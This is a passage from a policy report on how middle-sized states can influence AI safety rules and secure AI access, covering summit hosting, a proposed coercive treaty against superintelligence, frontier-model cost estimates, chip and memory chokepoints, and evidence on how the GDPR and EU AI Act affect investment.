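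Higgott thinks Canada could be first among equals in such a group if it chose to lead, because other countries respect it. Franklin (2026) sees another opening in the quarrel between the United States and its allies. China had little reason to trust Western middle powers on AI while they followed the United States on nearly every military question, but it may listen to them more now. Both arguments concern what Canada could do. So far, Carney's speech has raised the country's standing but has not produced an AI rule, and Canada's own AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

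Canada's effort to stay on good terms with both the United States and China has already proved risky. After Carney reached a limited trade deal with Beijing in January 2026, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods. An alliance of "like-minded democracies" would offend Washington less, but it would also exclude China and make Canada less useful as a neutral host.

Canada also shows the risk of relying on talent. Ilya Sutskever studied in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton and later helped found OpenAI in San Francisco. Canadian AI companies raised less than 2 per cent as much as American ones in 2025. Canadian scientists have plenty of influence over how the world understands AI risk, but they exert much of it through committees that other governments or the UN organise. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus included officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and India,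 but none from the Canadian government.

### Switzerland and the Gulf states

Switzerland will hold the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of preparations. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says she will help shape the summit's focus and encourage possible initiatives. Other organisations can hold preliminary events under an official "Road to Geneva" label. A meeting of digital-security businesses in Lausanne received the label and discussed sovereignty, security and governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The label gives local companies a part in the preparations and makes them visible to potential foreign customers.

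In *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, the business association digitalswitzerland says it wants the country to become "a trustworthy hub for AI investments". Nobody can judge this ambition until the summit has taken place, but it is at least cheap. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, so a single medium-sized research centre that came to Switzerland as a result might justify the expense.

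The Gulf states show that a country can become an AI hub without much safety diplomacy. They have cheap energy, state investment funds and land. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for five gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of all Singapore's data centres at the time. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI.

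Trust mattered here too, but in a narrower sense. American officials worried that advanced chips or the knowledge of how to use them would reach China. G42 sold its Chinese investments and removed Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The company became acceptable to Washington by cutting ties with Beijing, whereas a host of talks needs to be neutral. The Emirates may now try to be both a trusted hub and a host, since Swissinfo reports that they will hold the 2028 summit, the one after Geneva's. They have had little effect on safety rules so far.

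### Whether hosts soften the rules

A government seeking investment has a reason to avoid embarrassing investors. India, for example, announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and another $20 billion for technology start-ups at its New Delhi summit. The summit's declaration relied largely on phrases from past UN resolutions and did not mention frontier AI. Developers also made weaker promises than they had in Seoul in 2024, when they agreed to set limits on intolerable risk. In New Delhi they offered to share information about how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages.

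India had little reason to push for a stronger text, but this timing doesn't prove that it traded safety for data centres. The United States was refusing global governance, and many developing countries cared more about access than about frontier risks, so a host with no interest in investment might well have produced a similar text.

Defenders of hosting reply that a mild text keeps the necessary people present and that governments can add detail later. In the landmine negotiations, by contrast, other countries refused the exceptions the United States wanted, including one for mines in Korea, and it stayed out. The Hiroshima process gives the defenders some support, because its broad principles led to a code and then to published reports in less than two years. The reports gave customers and governments information that the principles had not. But they still carry no penalty, and adding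 detail to a scheme does not necessarily make it stricter for companies.

Switzerland has tried to protect its summit more directly. The Swiss Federal Council promised in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors' money will not influence the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. The rule is sensible for a conference that expects private money, but it doesn't cover influence from a company that isn't a sponsor and is deciding where to put a laboratory. The economics ministry is among the departments preparing the event.

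Singapore let experts write the 2026 Consensus and asked no government to sign it. The contributors, who included staff from Chinese and American companies, could therefore discuss loss of control over AI and the dangers of open-weight models frankly and at length. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Governments have to provide those, and they would again be negotiating with the companies they hope to attract.

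## Whether middle-sized states should press the AI powers or bargain for access

Hosting talks gives a country little leverage over a government that doesn't want an agreement. Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, therefore want middle powers to press the United States and China with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, force. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects such pressure to fail and wants these countries to bargain for access to American models. The think tanks Chatham House and Brookings want them to build enough AI capacity of their own that they don't depend completely on anyone.

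### The Conjecture and ControlAI treaty

The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the treaty's authors, argues that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best system will also improve it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power could then ally with one superpower and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty, a gamble the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The middle power would still have little or no say in whether that superpower kept control of its AI.

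Middle powers could start the treaty without Washington or Beijing. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The population threshold is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of the world's GDP but less than 10 per cent of its population. India and the EU alone would just pass both thresholds, but India has joined Pax Silica and wants more AI. Without India, several countries the size of Indonesia or Nigeria would have to sign.

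Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree on the response to each breach in advance, so that outsiders can predict it, and act together so that no single member takes all the retaliation. In extreme cases members would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, though the two most likely targets have nuclear weapons. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, but few governments would now agree that a training run is one.

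An outsider could escape the penalties by accepting inspections. For these, the proposal cites the verification rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That agreement would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available, but it relies on American and Chinese leadership from the start. Researchers at MIRI also argue that a partial coalition can succeed if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Middle powers hold a large share of the chips and factories but little of the cloud computing, and the most important factories are in Taiwan, which relies on American support against China.

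Conjecture and ControlAI expect the superpowers to join because each fears the other. As the coalition grows, staying outside does a country more harm, and either superpower could severely damage its rival by joining first. In the earlier two-country example, this amounts to making m, the penalty on a host with loose rules, very large. But g, the gain from winning, could still outweigh it. They accept that a government confident of reaching superintelligence soon might bear enormous losses for a chance of total victory, so they want the coalition in place before either power becomes that confident. The claim that the winner's advantage lasts forever should alarm middle powers into signing, but it also gives a superpower a reason to hold out. For the treaty to work, leaders in Washington and Beijing must also believe that they could lose control of what they build.

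### Leicht's objection to outside pressure

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the treaty proposal for admitting what coercion would take, but calls it "an outright impossible sell". The treaty gives members no way to back out gracefully, and members could gain a lot by defecting. A co-author of the proposal conceded in an online discussion that Washington could press members one at a time and that the first version did not address this. The co-author suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but thought governments would hold firm only if they deeply believed in the danger.

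Leicht argues more broadly that foreign rules once changed American technology because they drew little political attention. Mid-level officials negotiated them quietly, and companies had adapted before anyone senior objected. Now, he says, every government regards AI as strategic, and a developer that finds a foreign rule burdensome can ask the White House for help. He applies this argument to the EU's AI Act as well as the UN red lines campaign.

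Schwab and colleagues took up this critique by examining the rules of 20 jurisdictions. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The finding fits Leicht's view that middle powers don't steer development, though it also shows that few have tried. Schwab and colleagues think these states alone can't write treaties that bind frontier developers, but could build the machinery to implement them.

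Leicht also thinks these attempts do harm. American safety advocates have to answer the charge that they are importing European rules, and campaigners in Europe lose influence at home when they ask governments to use scarce bargaining power on the world's behalf. Some have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race. Senator Cruz's attack on European rules supports the point about American advocates. But Leicht doesn't measure the damage, and California passed its own law on frontier models a year after the EU did, so the association with Europe did not prevent legislation there.

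Leicht would have safety advocates work on what middle powers can control. Criminals may use AI against rich populations whose governments have prepared badly. Those governments can't change the models, so a warning should lead them to pay for defences, and Leicht thinks Europe's rearmament gives them an opportunity. The United States could tax its AI companies to compensate workers who lose their jobs, whereas a country would have less to tax if its workers' wages became American companies' profits. Uneven access to AI could also start wars, or drive a desperate state to cut off chip supplies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the positive case that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI well.

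Oladimeji, replying from Nigeria in a forum discussion, denies that national interest and global safety are separate, because a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians and is also more useful in international negotiations. This is a good argument for training officials, but it doesn't settle whether a country should risk its trade with the United States to slow a developer in California.

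### Buying access to frontier AI

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. A supplier may raise prices, which the customer can resist by keeping its software compatible with several models. A supplier short of computing power may ration foreign customers, so buying from data centres in several countries and owning some at home helps. Finally, a foreign government may cut off access. Leicht thinks no country can remove this risk at a bearable cost, but secure data centres for national security work and a second-rank developer such as Mistral would provide a fallback.

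On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes how a country could trade computing power for access to AI models. It would offer a developer about a gigawatt of data centre capacity within one to two years, and the developer would promise to release its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He prefers contracts with companies because the American government tends to reopen deals over unrelated disputes, as it did with Britain. A company that had invested in foreign data centres would also have a reason to lobby Washington on behalf of the host countries.

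The June 2026 order tests this plan. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than chips. Leicht calls the episode a red herring because everyone, including Americans, lost access. But a company that could check its users' nationality would have kept serving Americans, and a customer's contract does not override an export order.

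Equal commercial access would also leave out the models that matter most for security. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, Anthropic's Mythos can find unknown flaws in major operating systems, and the company first gave it to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to some 40 other organisations. Leicht accepts that allies that want such access would have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties with China.

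Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes a tougher bargain. Allies would supply chips in return for access to frontier AI, and would be ready to turn to China if Washington refused. Later they would demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. A government willing to make that demand could hardly reject the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty as too confrontational.

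### What an allied frontier model would cost

If Washington can't be trusted and second-best models are not good enough, the remaining option is to build a frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, though he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years ($bn) |
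|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support | 80 |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers and taking over public ones at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

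Governments would have to provide most of the money. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, bringing the price to about $600 billion by the end of 2026. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, because Britain, Japan and South Korea have more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Members would commit their money irrevocably so that none could withdraw it and leave.

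The project would still need American chips. Leicht suggests a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the United States blocked the sales. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to argue for allowing them. The request is modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling, but Leicht thinks the threat would be a risky use of the members' best bargaining asset. He doesn't expect any of this to happen and still prefers access deals.

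The blogger guywj replies in *The Future's Not Set* that allies should first pool the same assets to demand access. The hard part of both plans is holding the coalition together, and a coalition that survived the cheaper attempt could go on to build a model. This order makes financial sense, but a failed threat would give American companies reason to find other suppliers before the allies tried to build one.

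### Four paths to partial autonomy

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four less ambitious choices. A country can specialise in one part of the AI stack until others depend on it, as the Netherlands did in chipmaking machines. This takes years of investment and a willingness to block foreign takeovers. The paper describes Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 as a major strategic loss for Britain. A country can instead align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did, and get advanced technology quickly. It may then have to accept that superpower's standards, and has little recourse if the superpower's priorities change.

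Countries unwilling to align can share by buying computing power together and harmonising their rules. Chatham House thinks that small groups, such as the Nordic countries, may find this easier than the EU does. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise favours partnerships among countries with complementary strengths. The fourth path is to hedge, as Japan does by combining American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models. Hedging needs skilled buyers who can keep several suppliers' systems working together, and it may make every supplier's government suspicious.

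Under a Brookings proposal, Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool their work on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical uses, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. Members would share large training runs, computing power and testing, but keep control of their own applications. The proposal relies on public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so a binding promise to spend a small share on members' systems would give suppliers revenue to borrow against. Airbus grew through firm launch orders of this kind. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no product of its own, produced no rival to the American companies.

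Brookings calls its aim modest but estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, close to the price of Leicht's frontier project. The result would still depend on American hardware, since Japan's Noetra project, the suggested starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington might object anyway. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter stating that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is unclear whether the letter was sent.

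Both think tanks are mainly concerned with dependence. Under the Brookings plan, an AI system for hospitals could meet strict safety standards because its buyers would set them. But the plan would have little effect on how a frontier developer trains its next model.

### Chip machines and memory

Much of this argument depends on middle powers holding things the United States can't do without. The best example is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Each EU member licenses its own exports, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export them. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* argues that it would be far harder for the Netherlands to replace American markets and components than for Washington to do without Dutch consent. Washington can also use its Foreign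 Direct Product Rule to restrict exports of some machines made abroad.

To slow American AI, the Dutch would have to stop supplying the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the chips and memory it uses. Those factories are among ASML's largest customers. Tom's Hardware reports that a ban on selling even older types of machine to China could cost the company a quarter of its revenue. Machines already installed in Taiwan and South Korea would keep running, so the effect would be slow unless ASML also withdrew its maintenance engineers.

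The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports, but at America's request and against China. In 2023, after years of pressure, it extended its controls to some older machines. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* says that Washington even brought its support for Ukraine into the talks. Toby Sterling of Reuters reported that the Dutch trade minister attributed later export refusals to the risk of Chinese military use. Nobody in government has proposed using the machines as leverage for AI safety, but PauseAI (2025) asked the Dutch government and ASML to stop supplying developers of superintelligence, at a protest in Amsterdam that drew about 25 people.

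Guywj concludes from the Dutch talks that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage, because the United States could retaliate over defence, finance and trade. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which studies the same talks, notes that nobody had tested the theory empirically. The Dutch experience is a fair test of whether one small country can refuse an American request, but it is weaker evidence about a threat by many countries to stop supplies, which no one has made.

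South Korea's position in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, is nearly as strong. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the South Korean government can license exports. But the American company Micron also makes it, and South Korea got nearly a quarter of its export revenue from semiconductors in 2025. The United States could respond to an embargo by imposing tariffs or by reconsidering its deployment of the troops that help defend South Korea against North Korea. South Korea has never tied memory exports to AI safety.

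Supplying memory chips does not guarantee good treatment either. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, which American officials accused of having ties to China. SK Telecom belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix.

### Markets, energy and data

The EU can set conditions for selling AI to some 450 million people, and it has already used this power to impose safety duties on model developers through the AI Act. But if a developer refused to meet a condition, enforcing it would deprive European companies of that developer's models, and Washington could respond with tariffs. Small demands are easier to win. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, then restored it within about a month with clearer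 privacy notices and an age check. A demand to stop training a model would hurt OpenAI's business far more than these minor changes did.

Energy works better as an offer than as a threat. Governments, grid operators and local planners can give a developer power sooner than it could get it at home, though the project takes up land and may raise electricity prices for everyone else. Before construction, the developer can go to another country, and Washington can refuse to license the chips. Once the project is built, the host has a valuable building within its jurisdiction, but cutting off its power would deter future investors.

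Leicht and Chatham House disagree about how much the Emirates gained from such a deal. Chatham House says they won substantial concessions, including access to advanced models, while Leicht thinks they had to work hard just to get the chips and were in no position to demand more. Neither mentions a safety condition among the terms.

Data is the weakest of these assets for a government to use, because companies and hospitals hold most of it. Leicht says that American developers want partnerships with established industries partly for their data, and Brookings thinks factory records could give Japanese robotics an advantage. A manufacturer that withheld its records would lose the help of the best models, and a developer could look for similar records elsewhere or generate artificial ones. Once a model has been trained on the data, the owner can't remove what it learned. No government is known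 to have exchanged data for a promise on AI safety.

### The facts in dispute

Leicht and the treaty's proponents disagree partly about aims. The proponents want to prevent superintelligence, while Leicht wants middle powers to do well in a world where others may build it. They also disagree about factual questions that evidence could help resolve.

One question is whether a coalition of middle-sized states would hold. Nagy's *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* examines how Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to resist American tariffs together. He calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country has reason to seek its own deal. Mark Carney sees the same weakness as a reason to act together, because countries that bargain alone compete "to be the most accommodating" (quoted in China Focus' *The Alliance Tax*). GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers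 Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, wrote in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, though his government would benefit if they believed him.

Lawfare recounts that the allies did stay united against Washington over Greenland in early 2026, when they publicly considered trade retaliation. But a threat to an ally's territory is easier to explain to voters than a training run, so the tariff disputes are probably a better guide to how the allies would behave in an AI embargo. They would be more likely to stay united if members couldn't withdraw the money they put in, as Leicht proposes, or lost their benefits when they stopped contributing, as Brookings proposes.

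The value of having the best model is also uncertain. Leicht fears that a lead of a few months could compound as AI speeds up research. According to Brookings, cheap open-weight models close to the frontier already weaken the case for building another general-purpose model. American companies use Chinese models, which suggests that a lag of a few months matters little for much ordinary business. Such a lag matters more to a bank whose attackers have a newer model than its defenders, so a country might reasonably pay for frontier access for cyber defence and use cheaper models elsewhere.

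The treaty depends even more on what American and Chinese leaders believe. They would need little outside pressure to stop if they thought superintelligence would probably escape control, but an embargo would probably not be enough to stop them if they were sure it would bring lasting dominance. Pressure could change the outcome only if their views lie between these extremes, and nobody outside the two governments knows how close they are to either one.

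Every plan depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. A large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, the EU's first very large computing centres should open around mid-2028, and Noetra expects its robotics model around 2030. If superintelligence is ten years away, middle powers have time to build capacity before deciding whether to confront anyone. If it is two or three years away, most of what Brookings proposes would come too late, and so might the treaty, which would first have to win over countries that together have more than 1.5 billion people.

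## What safety rules cost a country in investment and growth

Any government considering a strict AI law has to guess how much business it would lose. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. That evidence suggests that a broad rule can noticeably reduce investment in start-ups, but it is much less informative about rules that cover only a handful of frontier developers.

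### Four kinds of cost

Compliance is the most visible cost, because companies must pay for staff, lawyers, documents and tests. When a rule delays a product, the company loses sales and customers go without it in the meantime. Meta, for example, planned to bring its AI assistant to the EU in 2024 but held it back until March 2025, after the Irish data protection authority objected to its plans to train on Europeans' posts. Rules can also deter founders from starting companies and investors from funding them. Companies deterred this way leave no records, so researchers have to infer how many there were. Existing companies can move offices, data centres or planned investments to another country.

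In the earlier two-country example, relocation counts as g, while compliance and delay count as part of c. A start-up that is never founded also counts as part of c, unless its would-be investors back a similar one abroad.

### Rules for a few developers and rules for many companies

The strictest duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act apply to a few very large companies. If one of them hired 50 people at $500,000 each solely to comply, it would spend $25 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025. A delay would hurt far more. Rivals release new models every few months, so a developer that had to wait three months for a regulator's approval could lose its lead. Neither the AI Act nor California's Senate Bill 53 makes frontier developers wait for such approval.

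The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to many more companies. They cover AI used in areas including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Even a firm with only ten employees that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, document how it works and provide for human oversight.

Published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules run to tens of thousands of euros per system. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives €29,300 a year, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems, which she attributes to the European Commission. The €29,300 figure is probably a forecast, because companies are not yet subject to the high-risk rules and it closely matches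 a figure in a study that the Commission ordered in 2021, three years before the Act became law. That amount would be nearly 6 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of €500,000.

The total cost depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission originally assumed that 5 to 15 per cent would. In 2022, the German organisation appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups, and 33 per cent expected their own systems to count as high-risk. Some may have misread the law, which was still in draft, but a company that is unsure whether a rule applies to it still has to pay for legal advice.

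In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, duties fall mainly on the companies that deploy or buy AI, on online platforms and on firms that regulators already supervise. Laufer and colleagues warn that putting every safety requirement on the firms that adapt models could burden small companies and reduce adoption. Rules for a few large developers should therefore harm growth less, but most governments cannot easily enforce such rules against any frontier developer.

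### Venture investment after the GDPR

The GDPR gave people more control over their data and set fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture investment in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world before and after the law took effect, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that European and American investment would have followed parallel paths without the law.

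After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for European ventures fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 per cent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals, and it was larger for companies selling to consumers than for those selling to businesses. The GDPR is a more likely cause than a general European slowdown, because the companies most exposed to it lost the most deals.

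The result compares Europe with the United States, so Europe may have lost fewer than a quarter of its deals. If the two markets were the same size and 13 of every 100 European deals had moved to the United States, Europe would have had 87 deals and the United States 113, a difference of 23 per cent. Comparing Europe with other countries gave similar results, which makes it less likely that deals moving to the United States explain the gap. The United States also cut corporate taxes in 2018, which could have widened the gap. The data end 11 months after the law took effect, and the fall was largest in the first six, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

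*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, addresses the tax problem. It compared industries that rely heavily on data with others in the same region, then compared Europe with the United States, so a tax cut that helped all American industries equally would not affect the result. In the European industries most exposed to the law, financing rounds with American investors and no EU ones fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. Americans also led fewer rounds. A lead investor usually vets the company and negotiates terms, so European founders may have lost expert judgement and contacts as well as money. This study also stops in 2019, so it can't show whether American investors later returned.

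### App exits after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. The apps that disappeared had few users and together held an average of 3.3 per cent of the market. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

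Their study has no proper comparison group, as they acknowledge, because the law covers any app that handles EU residents' data, wherever its developer is based. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six other countries, including India and Japan, the share ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. Either the law had nearly the same effect everywhere, or something else was removing apps.

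Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google removed the apps that disappeared. In 2018 it was clearing out more old and low-quality apps than ever before, and Apple's store saw no similar drop. This seriously weakens the claim that the law drove out a third of all apps. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control.

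Their survey of 650 German app developers is a more direct measure, though it leaves out developers who had already given up. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Lawmakers presumably intended some of these losses. Apps that asked for sensitive information were about twice as likely as others to disappear in the first quarter after the law took effect.

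### How far the results apply to AI

The investment results are most relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules. A new company making recruitment software, for example, resembles the young, data-dependent ventures that suffered most under the GDPR. Early-stage investment in such companies could well fall, but the GDPR studies can't show by how much, because the high-risk rules cover fewer companies than the GDPR, which applies to almost every business that handles personal data, and require more of each.

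The app results are less relevant because many apps are hobby projects that earn almost nothing, so a small extra cost is enough to end them. A company that makes diagnostic software for hospitals has more revenue at stake and already has to satisfy medical regulators. But its success is also hard to predict, and a rule that deters 40 small AI companies may deter one that would have become large.

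Neither result transfers well to frontier rules with a high computing threshold, which exempt nearly all start-ups. A company able to spend billions on training won't abandon a model because it needs more compliance staff. It might hesitate if it expected regulators to interpret a vague law harshly. Jia suggested that unclear rules and uneven enforcement had made some investors reluctant under the GDPR. Governments can reduce this uncertainty by explaining what they will accept, without weakening the rule.

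### Other reasons Europe is behind

Europe was behind the United States in AI investment long before it regulated AI. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and its high-risk duties have not begun, so only the expectation of these duties could have affected investment before that date. Britain left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI companies raised about $85 per inhabitant in 2025, compared with $64 in France and more than $800 in the United States, based on Stanford HAI's investment figures. But Britain kept the GDPR's main rules, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data protection.

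Suppose that European regulation had cut French AI investment by 26.1 per cent, the figure from the GDPR results. Removing the rules would then raise investment from $64 to about $87 per person, a gain well worth having, but one that would still leave France at barely a tenth of the American level.

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, written for the Commission, points to several larger obstacles. Funds in the EU raise 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 per cent in the United States. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A start-up that wants to sell across the EU faces 27 sets of national tax, company and employment law. Computing capacity is scarce in Europe, since most of it is in the United States and China. Draghi also blames regulation, and the European Commission, citing him in its *Commission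 Staff Working Document* (2025), concedes that accumulated rules have sometimes harmed competitiveness.

These obstacles reinforce one another. A company with plenty of capital can pay for lawyers and wait out a delay, so the same rule may harm companies more in Paris, where capital is scarcer, than in San Francisco.

### Where AI companies settle

According to the Draghi report, 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Relocation is a problem for Europe, but nearly all of these moves must have happened before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Draghi says the companies moved largely to find finance.

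Threats to leave are poor evidence of what companies will do. In appliedAI's survey, 16 per cent of start-ups said they were considering moving out of the EU or giving up AI development. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. OpenAI and Anthropic have also stayed in San Francisco even though California passed its own law on frontier models.

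AI companies' engineers, investors and commercial partners are hard to move together. Planned data centres are easier to redirect. Singapore, for example, lost projects to Johor, though because of a shortage of land and power rather than a safety rule.

### Europe's postponement and simplification

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the member states' final vote on 29 June 2026, and the new law came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The current dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026.

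| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
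| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement therefore helps makers of hiring software but not frontier developers. The law also relaxes a requirement to train staff in AI and extends some concessions for small companies to slightly larger ones.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives mainly practical reasons for the changes it made. Technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance "heavier than expected". The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Without a standard, each company must work out what a regulator will accept. Some of the cost that companies complain about therefore comes from the EU's delays in preparing the rules,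 and a stricter law might have cost them less if its standards had been ready.

The European Commission (2025) said its wider package of digital reforms would help European companies "grow and lead in technology" and could save them up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Eunews (2025) reported that lighter paperwork for smaller firms under the AI Act should save at least €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and says no comprehensive impact assessment supports the proposals. It adds that looser rules could strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate Europe's technology markets. By contrast, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and has only given itself more time.

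Even if the estimate of €225 million is right, it is about a thousandth of the difference between American and French AI investment in 2025. It is also an estimate of savings from avoided paperwork, which companies could spend on anything.

The postponement could provide better evidence in a year or two. If high-risk duties deter investors, funding for European recruitment and medical AI should recover relative to other European AI and to the same industries in the United States. This test would be weak, because an investor who buys shares in 2026 usually expects to hold them well beyond December 2027, when the postponement ends. A general increase in European AI investment would be even weaker evidence, since AI investment has been growing in countries with very different laws.

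### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines safety duties and industrial policy in one law. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act authorises the government to support research, training data and data centres. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess and reduce risks, but officials said in January that no existing model met all the criteria for this duty.

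The government said the law would build trust in an industry it wants to rank among the world's top three. It kept the penalties small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Shortly before the law took effect, Startup Alliance, a South Korean support organisation, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that only 2 per cent had a compliance plan. This suggests confusion and some future legal bills, but not necessarily lost investment.

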